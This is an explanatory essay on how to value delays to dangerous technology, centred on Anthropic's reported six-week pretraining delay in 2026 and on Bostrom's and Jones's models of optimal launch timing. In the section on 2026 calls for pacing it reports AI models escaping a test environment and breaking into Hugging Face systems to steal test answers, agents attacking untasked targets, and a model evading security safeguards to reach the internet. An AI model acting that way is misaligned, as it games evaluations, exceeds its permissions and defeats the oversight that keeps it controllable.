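# How to value interventions that only delay a dangerous outcome

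## What a delay changes and what it leaves unchanged

A delay intervention is a measure that makes a dangerous outcome or technology arrive later without itself making it safer. Lockdowns in the first year of Covid-19 put off infections that many people later had anyway, and arms-control treaties have held back weapons programmes for a time. Since 2023 people have argued about whether to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence. Such a delay also postpones whatever good the technology would have done. Whether it is worth that loss depends largely on what people do with the time gained.

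On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, announced that it would delay the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027 at the earliest. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous body of text, and a frontier model is one of the most capable AI models. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei explained that the company wants better protection for the model's weights, the learned numerical settings that a thief could copy. It also wants better alignment, meaning a closer match between how the model behaves and what people intend. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no security incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay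 if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring, where it had already moved dozens of others. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse had improved, and limited the internal use of one model pending more tests. Customers keep access to all their current Claude models.

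Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, if Chinese developers keep their pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated shortly beforehand that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, a six-week delay now holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

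Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pause moved the date. A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent these weeks on the later training stages anyway. Others replied that faking a pause would be reckless after such a public statement, and that reassigning researchers is expensive. The doubt is still fair, because the length of a delay is the gap between when something happens and when it would otherwise have happened, and nobody outside the company can observe the second date.

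Only part of Anthropic's package is strictly a delay intervention. Moving a hundred engineers to safety work could reduce the danger even if pretraining had started on time, and a company could postpone a training run without doing anything useful in the meantime. Judging a delay therefore requires separating it from the work done during it, and then asking how much of that work required the delay.

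Delays to AI also differ in how much they stop. A pause stops all advances in AI capabilities for a period, though existing systems may stay in use. In a slowdown, capabilities keep improving, but more slowly. A compute limit caps the computing power available for developing AI, or the share of it that may go to capability research. A loose cap produces a slowdown and a very tight one something close to a pause, but it is hard to predict how long a cap would delay AI progress, because better methods get more out of the same machines. By these definitions, Anthropic's decision is a slowdown at one company, although headline writers called it a pause.

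### The calls for pacing in 2026

The decision followed four months of public argument. In July two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that society may need the option to buy time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement's web page lists 1,171 signatories, but Willison, a software blogger, later counted 1,324.

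The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause but did not want a pause, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went a little further that week, saying he had discussed a "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

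By September Amodei was asking for the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

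Altman agreed within hours and promised outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, and quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that competition makes the risks worse but asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that the man proposing to set the pace was winning the race. A delay can be useful even if the motive behind it is suspect, but such a motive is a reason to have someone else check the delay, as the embedded evaluators are supposed to do.

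OpenAI has delayed training too. In September it put off training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing limits on how far machine intelligence should exceed human intelligence.

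Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the US government's objection a few days before Amodei's September essay. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese would not, and if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him alongside a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei accepts much of Bessent's premise and also calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he argues, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

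Both men can be right about different delays. Bessent's argument is strong against a long stop by America alone. It is much weaker against a delay shorter than the American lead, and it does not apply to one that China joins. The two governments have since taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help with trust but would not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### Later and less likely

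Suppose that a new technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the year after its launch, and no chance after that. Its makers plan to launch it at the start of 2027, but a government makes them wait a year, and nobody uses that year to reduce the risk. The delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe in 2027 from 10 percent to zero, but the chance that the technology ever causes one is still 10 percent.

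A one-year delay removes the risk in 2027 but doesn't by itself change the chance that the catastrophe eventually happens, so people will judge it differently depending on whether they look only at 2027 or at the whole future. The year still has value, because everyone who would have died in 2027 gets to live through it. If researchers use the year to find a flaw, and the chance of catastrophe at launch drops from 10 percent to 8 percent, the delay also lowers the chance that the catastrophe ever happens by two percentage points. Much of the disagreement over delaying AI is about whether this second benefit exists and how large it is.

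In his November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. If the probability were fixed, a delay could change only when the disaster might happen. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts more than he argues. He grants that careful work solves most of the safety problems of today's systems, but finds Anthropic's standard of care badly inadequate for the much more capable ones it means to build. It seems hard to deny that the risk can change, but the essay's general case for care does not establish how much of it a few months of careful work would remove.

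### Hazard rates

The hazard rate measures how fast danger arrives over time. It is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is 0.01 a month, about 10 of 1,000 worlds in the same position have a catastrophe in the first month. About 1 percent of the remaining 990 have one in the second month, and so on.

Adding the rate up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. Twelve months at 0.01 make H = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe within the period is

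1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. It comes out slightly below 12 because a world that has already had its catastrophe drops out of the count. Over longer periods the gap widens: five years at the same rate give H = 0.6 and a probability of 45 percent. The convenience of H is that hazards add. If safety work halves the rate after six months, the year's total is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, and the probability is 8.6 percent.

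State hazard is danger that builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. A company runs this kind of hazard while it keeps a model's weights on servers that a skilled thief could break into. If the hazard is 0.002 a month, six months add 0.012 to H and a year adds 0.024.

Step hazard is the risk that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. Suppose training and deploying the next model carries a 3 percent chance of disaster because its developers have misjudged how it will behave. Delaying the start from November to January leaves the chance at 3 percent unless the developers use the extra weeks to find their mistake.

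During a delay, the world still faces background hazard, the yearly risk from everything other than the delayed technology, such as nuclear war or a natural pandemic. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, the total is about 1 percent over a ten-year delay and about 0.01 percent over a six-week delay. This matters for AI only to the extent that AI would have reduced those other dangers.

State hazard is awkward to account for because a delay prolongs one state and postpones another. While Anthropic waits, its current models stay in use and whatever danger they pose keeps accumulating, but the danger from using their successor has not begun. If the rates were 0.001 a month for the old models and 0.004 once the new one replaces them, each month of waiting would lower the total so far by 0.003. Whether that saving lasts depends on when the successor's danger ends. If it ends on a date that the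 delay does not affect, such as when defenders finish repairing the world's vulnerable software, a later start shortens the exposure and the saving lasts. But if people learn to handle the new model only by using it, its dangerous period may last a year from launch, whenever the launch comes. The delay then postpones that year without shortening it, and each month of delay adds a month of danger from the old models.

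### What the worth of a delay depends on

The value of a delay depends first on how fast the risk falls during it. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. This is an expert's judgement, and nobody has measured the safety productivity of AI research, meaning how much a given amount of it lowers the risk. A six-week delay is also only about a ninth as long as the shorter period he has in mind.

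Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his own father died of an illness for which a cure came a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented, and a person who thinks the risk is small will find those deaths hard to justify. Delay hurts the company too, though Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that investors saw six weeks as a serious loss.

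A delay can also be valuable because it gives people time to learn more before they must decide. Anthropic has said it will review its progress in January and may wait longer. That review is useful only if the company could find a result that would make it wait longer, and would recognise that result.

A delay of the same length can be nearly useless in one year and valuable in another. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive or act on their own to any significant degree. He compares studying them for those faults to studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless material for such study.

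The last quantity is how much of the delay remains when the dangerous system comes into use, since only that time counts. In August OpenAI said it would slow development of its model Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, and by early September it had released GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic expects to recover part of its six weeks through research it has not stopped, and its rivals have not promised to wait.

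## The basic calculation: when falling risk repays the wait

A patient with serious heart disease may put off a risky operation, hoping to find a more skilled surgeon, but each month of waiting carries some chance of a fatal heart attack. The best date depends on how fast the surgery is getting safer and how fast the disease kills. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares this decision to deciding when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Writing the comparison in symbols gives a short rule for when to stop waiting.

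### Deriving the waiting rule

Suppose there is a single launch, t years from now, which goes either very well or catastrophically. If it took place today, the chance of catastrophe would be P₀. Safety research lowers that chance at a steady proportional rate r, so at time t it is

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−rt).

With r at 10 percent a year, the risk falls by a little under a tenth of its value each year. A risk that starts at 50 percent is down to 30 percent after five years and 18 percent after ten.

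During the wait the background hazard, m, continues. The chance of getting through t years of it is e^(−mt). Suppose also that life after a good launch would be worth so much that life before it hardly counts. Then the only thing to maximise is the chance of reaching a good launch, W:

W(t) = e^(−mt) · (1 − P(t)).

A longer wait shrinks the first factor and raises the second. To see which change is larger, take someone who could launch now, with a chance 1 − P of success, and who considers waiting a little longer. Per year of waiting, the fall in launch risk adds r × P to the chance of success. The background hazard takes away m × (1 − P), because it can strike first and destroy a success that would otherwise have happened. Waiting pays as long as

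r × P > m × (1 − P), which is the same as P > m / (m + r).

Setting the derivative of W(t) to zero gives the same condition. One should therefore wait until the risk has fallen to m/(m + r), and then launch. Getting there takes

t* = (1/r) · ln(P₀ · (m + r) / m)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the risk is already at or below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

The threshold does not depend on the starting risk, P₀. A world that starts at 80 percent risk should launch at the same level of risk as one that starts at 50 percent, but it reaches that level about five years later if r is 10 percent.

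### A worked example

Suppose P₀ is 50 percent and m is 2.5 percent a year. Bostrom uses this figure for m because people now alive have about 40 years left on average, which corresponds to a yearly death rate of one in 40. If r is 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent, and the risk falls that far in about 9 years. Waiting until then raises the chance of reaching a good launch from 50 to 64 percent.

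Most of that gain comes early: a five-year wait already raises the chance to 61 percent. Waiting too long lowers it again. After twenty years the chance is down to 57 percent, and a wait of more than about 26 years gives a lower chance than launching on the first day.

The next table keeps P₀ and m as they are and changes only the speed of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk (r) | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait | Chance of reaching a good launch |
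|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.1 years | 54% |
| 10% | 20% | 9.2 years | 64% |
| 20% | 11% | 7.5 years | 74% |
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 90% |

If the launch risk falls at 1 percent a year, the threshold is 71 percent, so a risk of 50 percent is low enough to launch. This is because a year of waiting would take only half a percentage point off the launch risk, while the background hazard would add 1.25 points to the overall risk. At 100 percent a year (a continuous rate, under which the risk falls by about 63 percent each year), the threshold is far lower, but the risk drops below it within about three years.

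The best wait is longest, at a little over nine years, when r is about 8 percent. At that rate, research reduces the risk fast enough to make each further year worthwhile, but too slowly to remove most of it soon. Finding out that safety research works better than expected can therefore make the best launch date later or earlier. If r turns out to be 10 percent instead of 5, the best wait grows by a year. If it turns out to be 20 percent instead of 10, the best wait shrinks by more than a year and a half. The chance of a good launch rises in both cases.

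The result depends even more on m. If r stays at 10 percent but m is 0.1 percent a year, which might be a fair figure for someone who counts only disasters that would end humanity, not individual deaths, the threshold drops to about 1 percent. The wait grows to 39 years, with a 95 percent chance of a good launch at the end. Two people who agree about the danger of AI and the pace of safety research can therefore differ by thirty years on the best launch date because they disagree about which losses m should count.

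Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) uses the second kind of m. It compares the background extinction rate with the risk of the launch, and the only goal is for humanity to survive to make full use of an aligned superintelligence. Its rule is more general because the launch risk need not fall at a steady rate. The time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success no longer exceeds the background extinction rate. Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

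The same model also implies that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level, humanity should eventually launch no matter how dangerous the technology still is, because waiting forever is certain to end in extinction from another cause. This argument is valid, but it depends heavily on the assumption that people cannot reduce the background hazard by other means. If better control of pathogens and nuclear weapons could bring that hazard towards zero, the case for eventually launching at any risk would disappear.

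### Bostrom's results

Bostrom looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected life. He assumes that after a good launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years of life on average. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen their expected life at any risk below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years for certain.

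The acceptable risk is much lower when waiting is possible. Bostrom also counts the years people live before the launch, which changes the threshold to (m − m₁)/(m + r), where m₁ is the yearly risk of death after the launch, one in 1,400. If research cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent. Someone who would accept a 97 percent risk if the alternative were never launching should therefore wait about eight months if the risk is 20 percent and falling at that rate.

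The years people live before launch have little effect on Bostrom's best wait because he assumes superintelligence would add so many years of life. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, and leaving out the years before launch would shorten it by only about three months. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, his formula would give a best wait of nearly 20 years.

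The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* cover starting risks from 1 to 99 percent. At 1 percent, it is nearly always best to launch superintelligence at once. At 50 percent, the best wait is 3.9 years if research halves the risk each year, and 1.7 years if it cuts the risk by 90 percent each year. The best wait is decades long only when a launch today would almost certainly fail and research is slow. For example, it is 58 years when the starting risk is 99 percent and research cuts the risk by 0.1 percent a year.

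Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour an immediate launch even at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. With no discounting and no difference in the quality of life, this happens when safety research makes no progress at all, because waiting then gains nothing and the choice is again between now and never. Someone who finds this answer absurd may just not believe that research could be so useless. Haggstrom's more basic objection is that most people would never trade a high chance of extinction for a very long life, and that counting only the wellbeing of people now alive leaves out what they want for later generations.

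Bostrom then changes the value of a year of life, first by discounting, which here means counting a year for less simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years count for about 33 years and the present 40 for about 18. A good outcome is then worth less than twice what people stand to lose, down from 35 times. That makes the gamble less attractive, so the best wait in the central case (a starting risk of 50 percent and yearly cuts of 10 percent) rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

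If a year of life after the launch is also twice as good as a year now, each year of delay loses more, and the wait falls to 6.7 years. Further improvements have a limited effect because a better future increases the loss from a failed launch as well as the loss from delay. However good life after the launch might be, the threshold cannot rise above (m + ρ)/(m + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. In this case the limit is 34 percent, so even an infinitely good future would justify a wait of about three and a half years.

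Discounting can therefore move the date either way, as the table shows for the central case, using the formulas in Bostrom's appendices.

| Discount rate | Best wait if life after launch is no better | Best wait if it is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

If the launch only makes life longer, the benefit comes in distant centuries, to which an impatient person gives little weight. The danger of dying in the launch is near, so impatience is a reason to delay. If the launch also makes life better, the improvement starts that day, which gives an impatient person a reason to launch sooner. But when research reduces the risk slowly, impatience can again favor a longer wait. With a starting risk of 80 percent and yearly cuts of 1 percent, raising the discount rate from 1.5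 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 22 to 31 years, even though life afterwards is twice as good.

Risk aversion lengthens the wait. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the expected number of years is the same. Bostrom models this by counting each additional year a little less than the one before, by an amount he takes from health economics studies. In the central case, with 3 percent discounting and life twice as good, the wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years and the risk at launch falls from about 25 to 21 percent.

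The value of m affects the wait more than any of these refinements does. In the central case, nearly all the waits are between six and thirteen years, whereas changing from individual deaths to human extinction added thirty years. Bostrom's single-digit delays therefore depend largely on his decision to count gains and losses to people alive now.

### One launch, a known rate and one decision-maker

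Superintelligence may arrive through many small releases. Bostrom grants this but expects the basic trade-off to carry over. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) analyzes a case with no single launch, where the danger comes from operating AI models (the state hazard) and from advancing to stronger ones (the step hazard). Safety knowledge then protects every later model, so a month of research does more good than it would if it protected only one launch.

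But suppose the AI systems already in use add two percentage points a year to m during the wait, and a good launch of their successor would end that danger. In the worked example, the threshold then rises from 20 to 31 percent, and the best wait falls from 9 years to under 5. If the successor would not end the danger, those two points are no reason to launch sooner. How far Bostrom's results apply to gradual AI development depends a good deal on whether the successor would end it, and we can't determine that from a model with one launch date.

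The rule also needs a value for r, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured. The rate may also vary over time, since early findings may come more easily than later ones. Different waits can still be compared without knowing r. Suppose that rates of 1, 10 and 100 percent a year seem equally likely, and that P₀ and m are 50 and 2.5 percent as before. Launching at once gives a 50 percent chance of success whatever r is. Waiting nine years, which is best for the middle rate, gives about 62 percent on average. Waiting three years gives about 66 percent, and the best fixed wait is only some months longer.

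Three years is a good choice here because the wait lowers the chance of success by only about two points if research turns out to be nearly useless, but raises it by 40 if research turns out to be very productive. This holds only when the starting risk is high. If the risk today were 5 percent, a three-year wait would lower the chance of success at all three rates. So for a delay of a few years, knowing roughly how dangerous a launch would be today can matter more than knowing exactly how fast the danger is falling. Tests during the wait might reveal either number, but a fixed date doesn't take the results into account.

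A reader of Bostrom's paper raised another difficulty in an online discussion headed *The go/no-go model is not meant to show...*, where Bostrom denied having called a 97 percent risk acceptable. The reader argued that if the calculation gives a delay of three years today, it will give three years again next year, and the launch will never come. In the basic model, however, the launch date does not move, because a year of waiting lowers the risk and so makes the remaining wait a year shorter. The worry is sound if the risk has not fallen as expected, or if people do not behave as the model assumes. They might put off the launch each time the date arrived, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. He adds that delay could go on indefinitely if the decision always lay with people young and healthy enough to gain from waiting.

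The assumption of a single decision-maker is the least realistic. Bostrom writes that nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, and he declines to draw policy recommendations from his results. The people who influence the date also have different values of m. A government that fears a nuclear attack may put its background hazard at 1 percent a year, while humanity as a whole faces 0.1 percent. With r at 10 percent, that government would launch once the risk fell to 9 percent, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 percent.

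Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the danger to humanity. If the technique cut the launch risk from 12 to 8 percent, the government would launch at once instead of continuing to wait. The harm is smaller if the government would have launched at 9 percent within a few years anyway, because the technique then makes the launch earlier but slightly safer. Safety research can therefore shorten a delay as well as make use of it.

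Who is entitled to choose the date is a separate question. Haggstrom points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent, and argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Changing m or r does not resolve this objection, because it concerns who may impose a risk on everyone else, however favourable the odds.

A company with a lead of a few months cannot choose a nine-year wait, but the calculation also applies to a delay of a few weeks. With a starting risk of 50 percent, m at 2.5 percent and r at 10 percent, delaying the launch by six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay to its training run, raises the chance of a good outcome by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be a large benefit for so short a delay, but it requires the first dangerous launch anywhere in the world to come six weeks later. If a rival launches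 on the original date at the original risk, the gain is zero.

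## What waiting costs and whose losses count

If a technology is purely harmful, the only downside of delaying it is the effort of arranging the delay. Superintelligence might also cure diseases and slow ageing, so people it would have saved could die during a delay. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 7 million in six weeks and 62 million in a year.

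Those totals are upper limits on the lives lost to the delay. A death counts against the delay only if the launch would have gone well and its benefits would have reached that person in time. The Stanford economist Charles Jones doubts that the benefits will come quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth speeds up only once machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, whereas someone could use an AI that excels only at software to attack the financial system or a virology lab. If clinical trials are the bottleneck for new cures, delaying AI by a year might postpone the cures by less than a year. But if cures always arrive ten years after the launch, launching a year later postpones them by a full year.

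### A year in which nothing improves

Suppose a government postpones the launch of superintelligence by a year and researchers learn nothing from the delay. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the launch was going to kill everyone, the delay gives each person about one more year of life. If it was going to succeed, one person in 40 dies during the wait and misses 1,400 years, an average loss of 35 years per person. The extra year before the launch offsets one year of that loss, leaving a net loss of 34 years.

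With a chance P of catastrophe, the idle year therefore pays only if

P × 1 > (1 − P) × 34, which means P > 34/35, or about 97 percent.

If the risk is 50 percent, people gain half a year on average and lose 17 years. If it is 10 percent, they gain about five weeks and lose about 30 years.

The same threshold applies to the choice between launching now and never launching, because Bostrom's death rate is constant. Someone who has waited one idle year still has 40 years left on average and faces the same launch risk, so the choice is the same as before. If the first idle year is worth waiting, so is every later one, and waiting every year means never launching.

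The 97 percent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. If it added nothing, any delay would be worthwhile. Someone who doubts that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old has no reason to accept a threshold near 97 percent.

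Bostrom's death rate is also too high for the near future. If one person in 40 died each year, annual deaths would exceed 200 million, over three times the actual number. People do have about 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths are decades away. At the real rate of about 0.75 percent a year, an idle year before a successful launch deprives people of nine or ten years of life on average, and it is worthwhile once the risk exceeds roughly 90 percent.

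This correction matters more when research is making progress. Over the next two decades, people now alive will face a death rate closer to 1 percent. Using that rate in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best wait in his central case from 9.4 to about 17 years. So the case for haste is weaker than it appears in his tables, even for people who care only about those now alive.

### The old, the sick and the poor

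The best time to launch differs widely between people, which an average doesn't show. In the same central case, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with eight years to live should favour launching at once, because the risk is already below their threshold of 54 percent. Someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait almost 13 years. A healthy 20-year-old has even less reason to hurry at first, since a successful launch would only preserve their already low death rate.

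People whose lives are hard have less to lose from a failed launch of superintelligence and more to gain from a good one, so Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want it sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off, a position called prioritarianism, which makes the best date earlier still. People in poor countries also have less time to wait on average. Their populations are younger, but people in rich countries live so much longer that they still have more years left.

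The argument that the poor have most to lose by waiting also requires the benefits to reach them in time. In Bostrom's model, a successful launch lowers everyone's death rate at once. If expensive treatments went to rich countries first and took 20 years to spread, many poor people would die before the treatments reached them. Bostrom leaves aside the question of which countries and individuals would gain most from AI.

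Some people think that about 70 years make a full life and that further years add little. This view would favour longer delays, because the young would have the strongest claim and an early launch could deprive them of years that the old have already had. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks people associate old age with illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which superintelligence might remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives even when they are ill, but weaker evidence that anyone would value life after 1,200 years as much as life in their eighties.

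People also care about one another. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom objects that they do so only because Bostrom leaves out everyone who is not alive today. Most people who hope that humanity has a future hope for it on behalf of later generations, who cannot care about them in return.

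### Counting people who may never exist

Bostrom made the best-known case for counting potential lives. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy and many others. If it has 10 trillion stars and each could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential human lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed.

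Bostrom nonetheless concluded that lowering the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a small part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if humanity had only one billion years ahead of it, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1 percent of the total, about as much as humanity would gain by lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom therefore wrote that a one-point reduction would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion.

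No real delay could be that long, because other dangers continue throughout. If they carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by nearly 0.1 percentage points to break even. This is about a million times more than one part in a billion, though still modest. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of delay is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, and the lost year hardly matters.

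The argument also requires people to care about the distant future almost as much as about the present. Bostrom thought his conclusion could survive some discounting. But if the future is worth the same amount every year and people discount it at 1 percent a year, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies only about a year of delay, which makes speed and safety comparable again.

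Haggstrom writes that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* came as a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Yet Bostrom had already written in 2003 that people who hold a person-affecting view must balance safety against speed, because they care whether people now alive survive long enough to benefit. The later paper quantifies that tradeoff.

### Jones's models of growth and extinction

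Economists usually measure the benefits of a technology by how much it raises consumption. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk such benefits could justify. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People should go on using it as long as

δ × v < g,

where δ is the yearly risk, g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American regulators' figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. The risk then costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption and the growth is worth 10 percent, so using AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

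How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call log utility, v rises very slowly and people should use AI for 40 years. That would make them 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient, γ, of 2), they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost is 12 percent of consumption and the benefit is 10 percent, so they should never start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, but the example shows how much the answer depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows.

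In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and all the risk comes at that moment. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth taking.

| What AI brings if it goes well | γ = 1.01 (close to log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 27% |
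| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Jones prefers the assumptions in the last two columns, which put a ceiling on how much consumption can improve a life. Even infinite wealth then justifies only a small risk. Longer life can justify a larger one, because extinction and ordinary death threaten the same thing, so reducing one risk can directly offset the other. Halving the death rate, which in this model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable. Bostrom's high thresholds also come mainly from longer lives. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no great medical advances should therefore accept far less risk.

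Jones's model also supports part of Bostrom's argument about the poor. With γ at 2 and growth at 10 percent, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent, because extra consumption would benefit them more.

In this model, giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI improves health. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does nothing for health, as a reader of *Astronomical Waste* would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

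Jones's calculation answers a different question from Bostrom's argument of 2003, so the two do not contradict each other. In Jones's model, society must adopt AI now or do without it forever, and refusing it would shorten every later life. A ten-year delay would shorten only the lives of people who died before the benefits came. A threshold of 91 percent is therefore not an argument against a delay that makes AI safer, and neither is Bostrom's 97 percent. Jones says that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be lowered, and to apply his calculations once it cannot.

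Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 note on the post, the code behind the results for pauses had an error and missed the best overall choice. In the corrected results, some pause is best under certain assumptions.

### Killing most people for the sake of the rest

Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has a one-in-ten chance of dying either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones warns at the end of his paper that they might accept less risk than he calculates. The same warning applies to Bostrom's paper.

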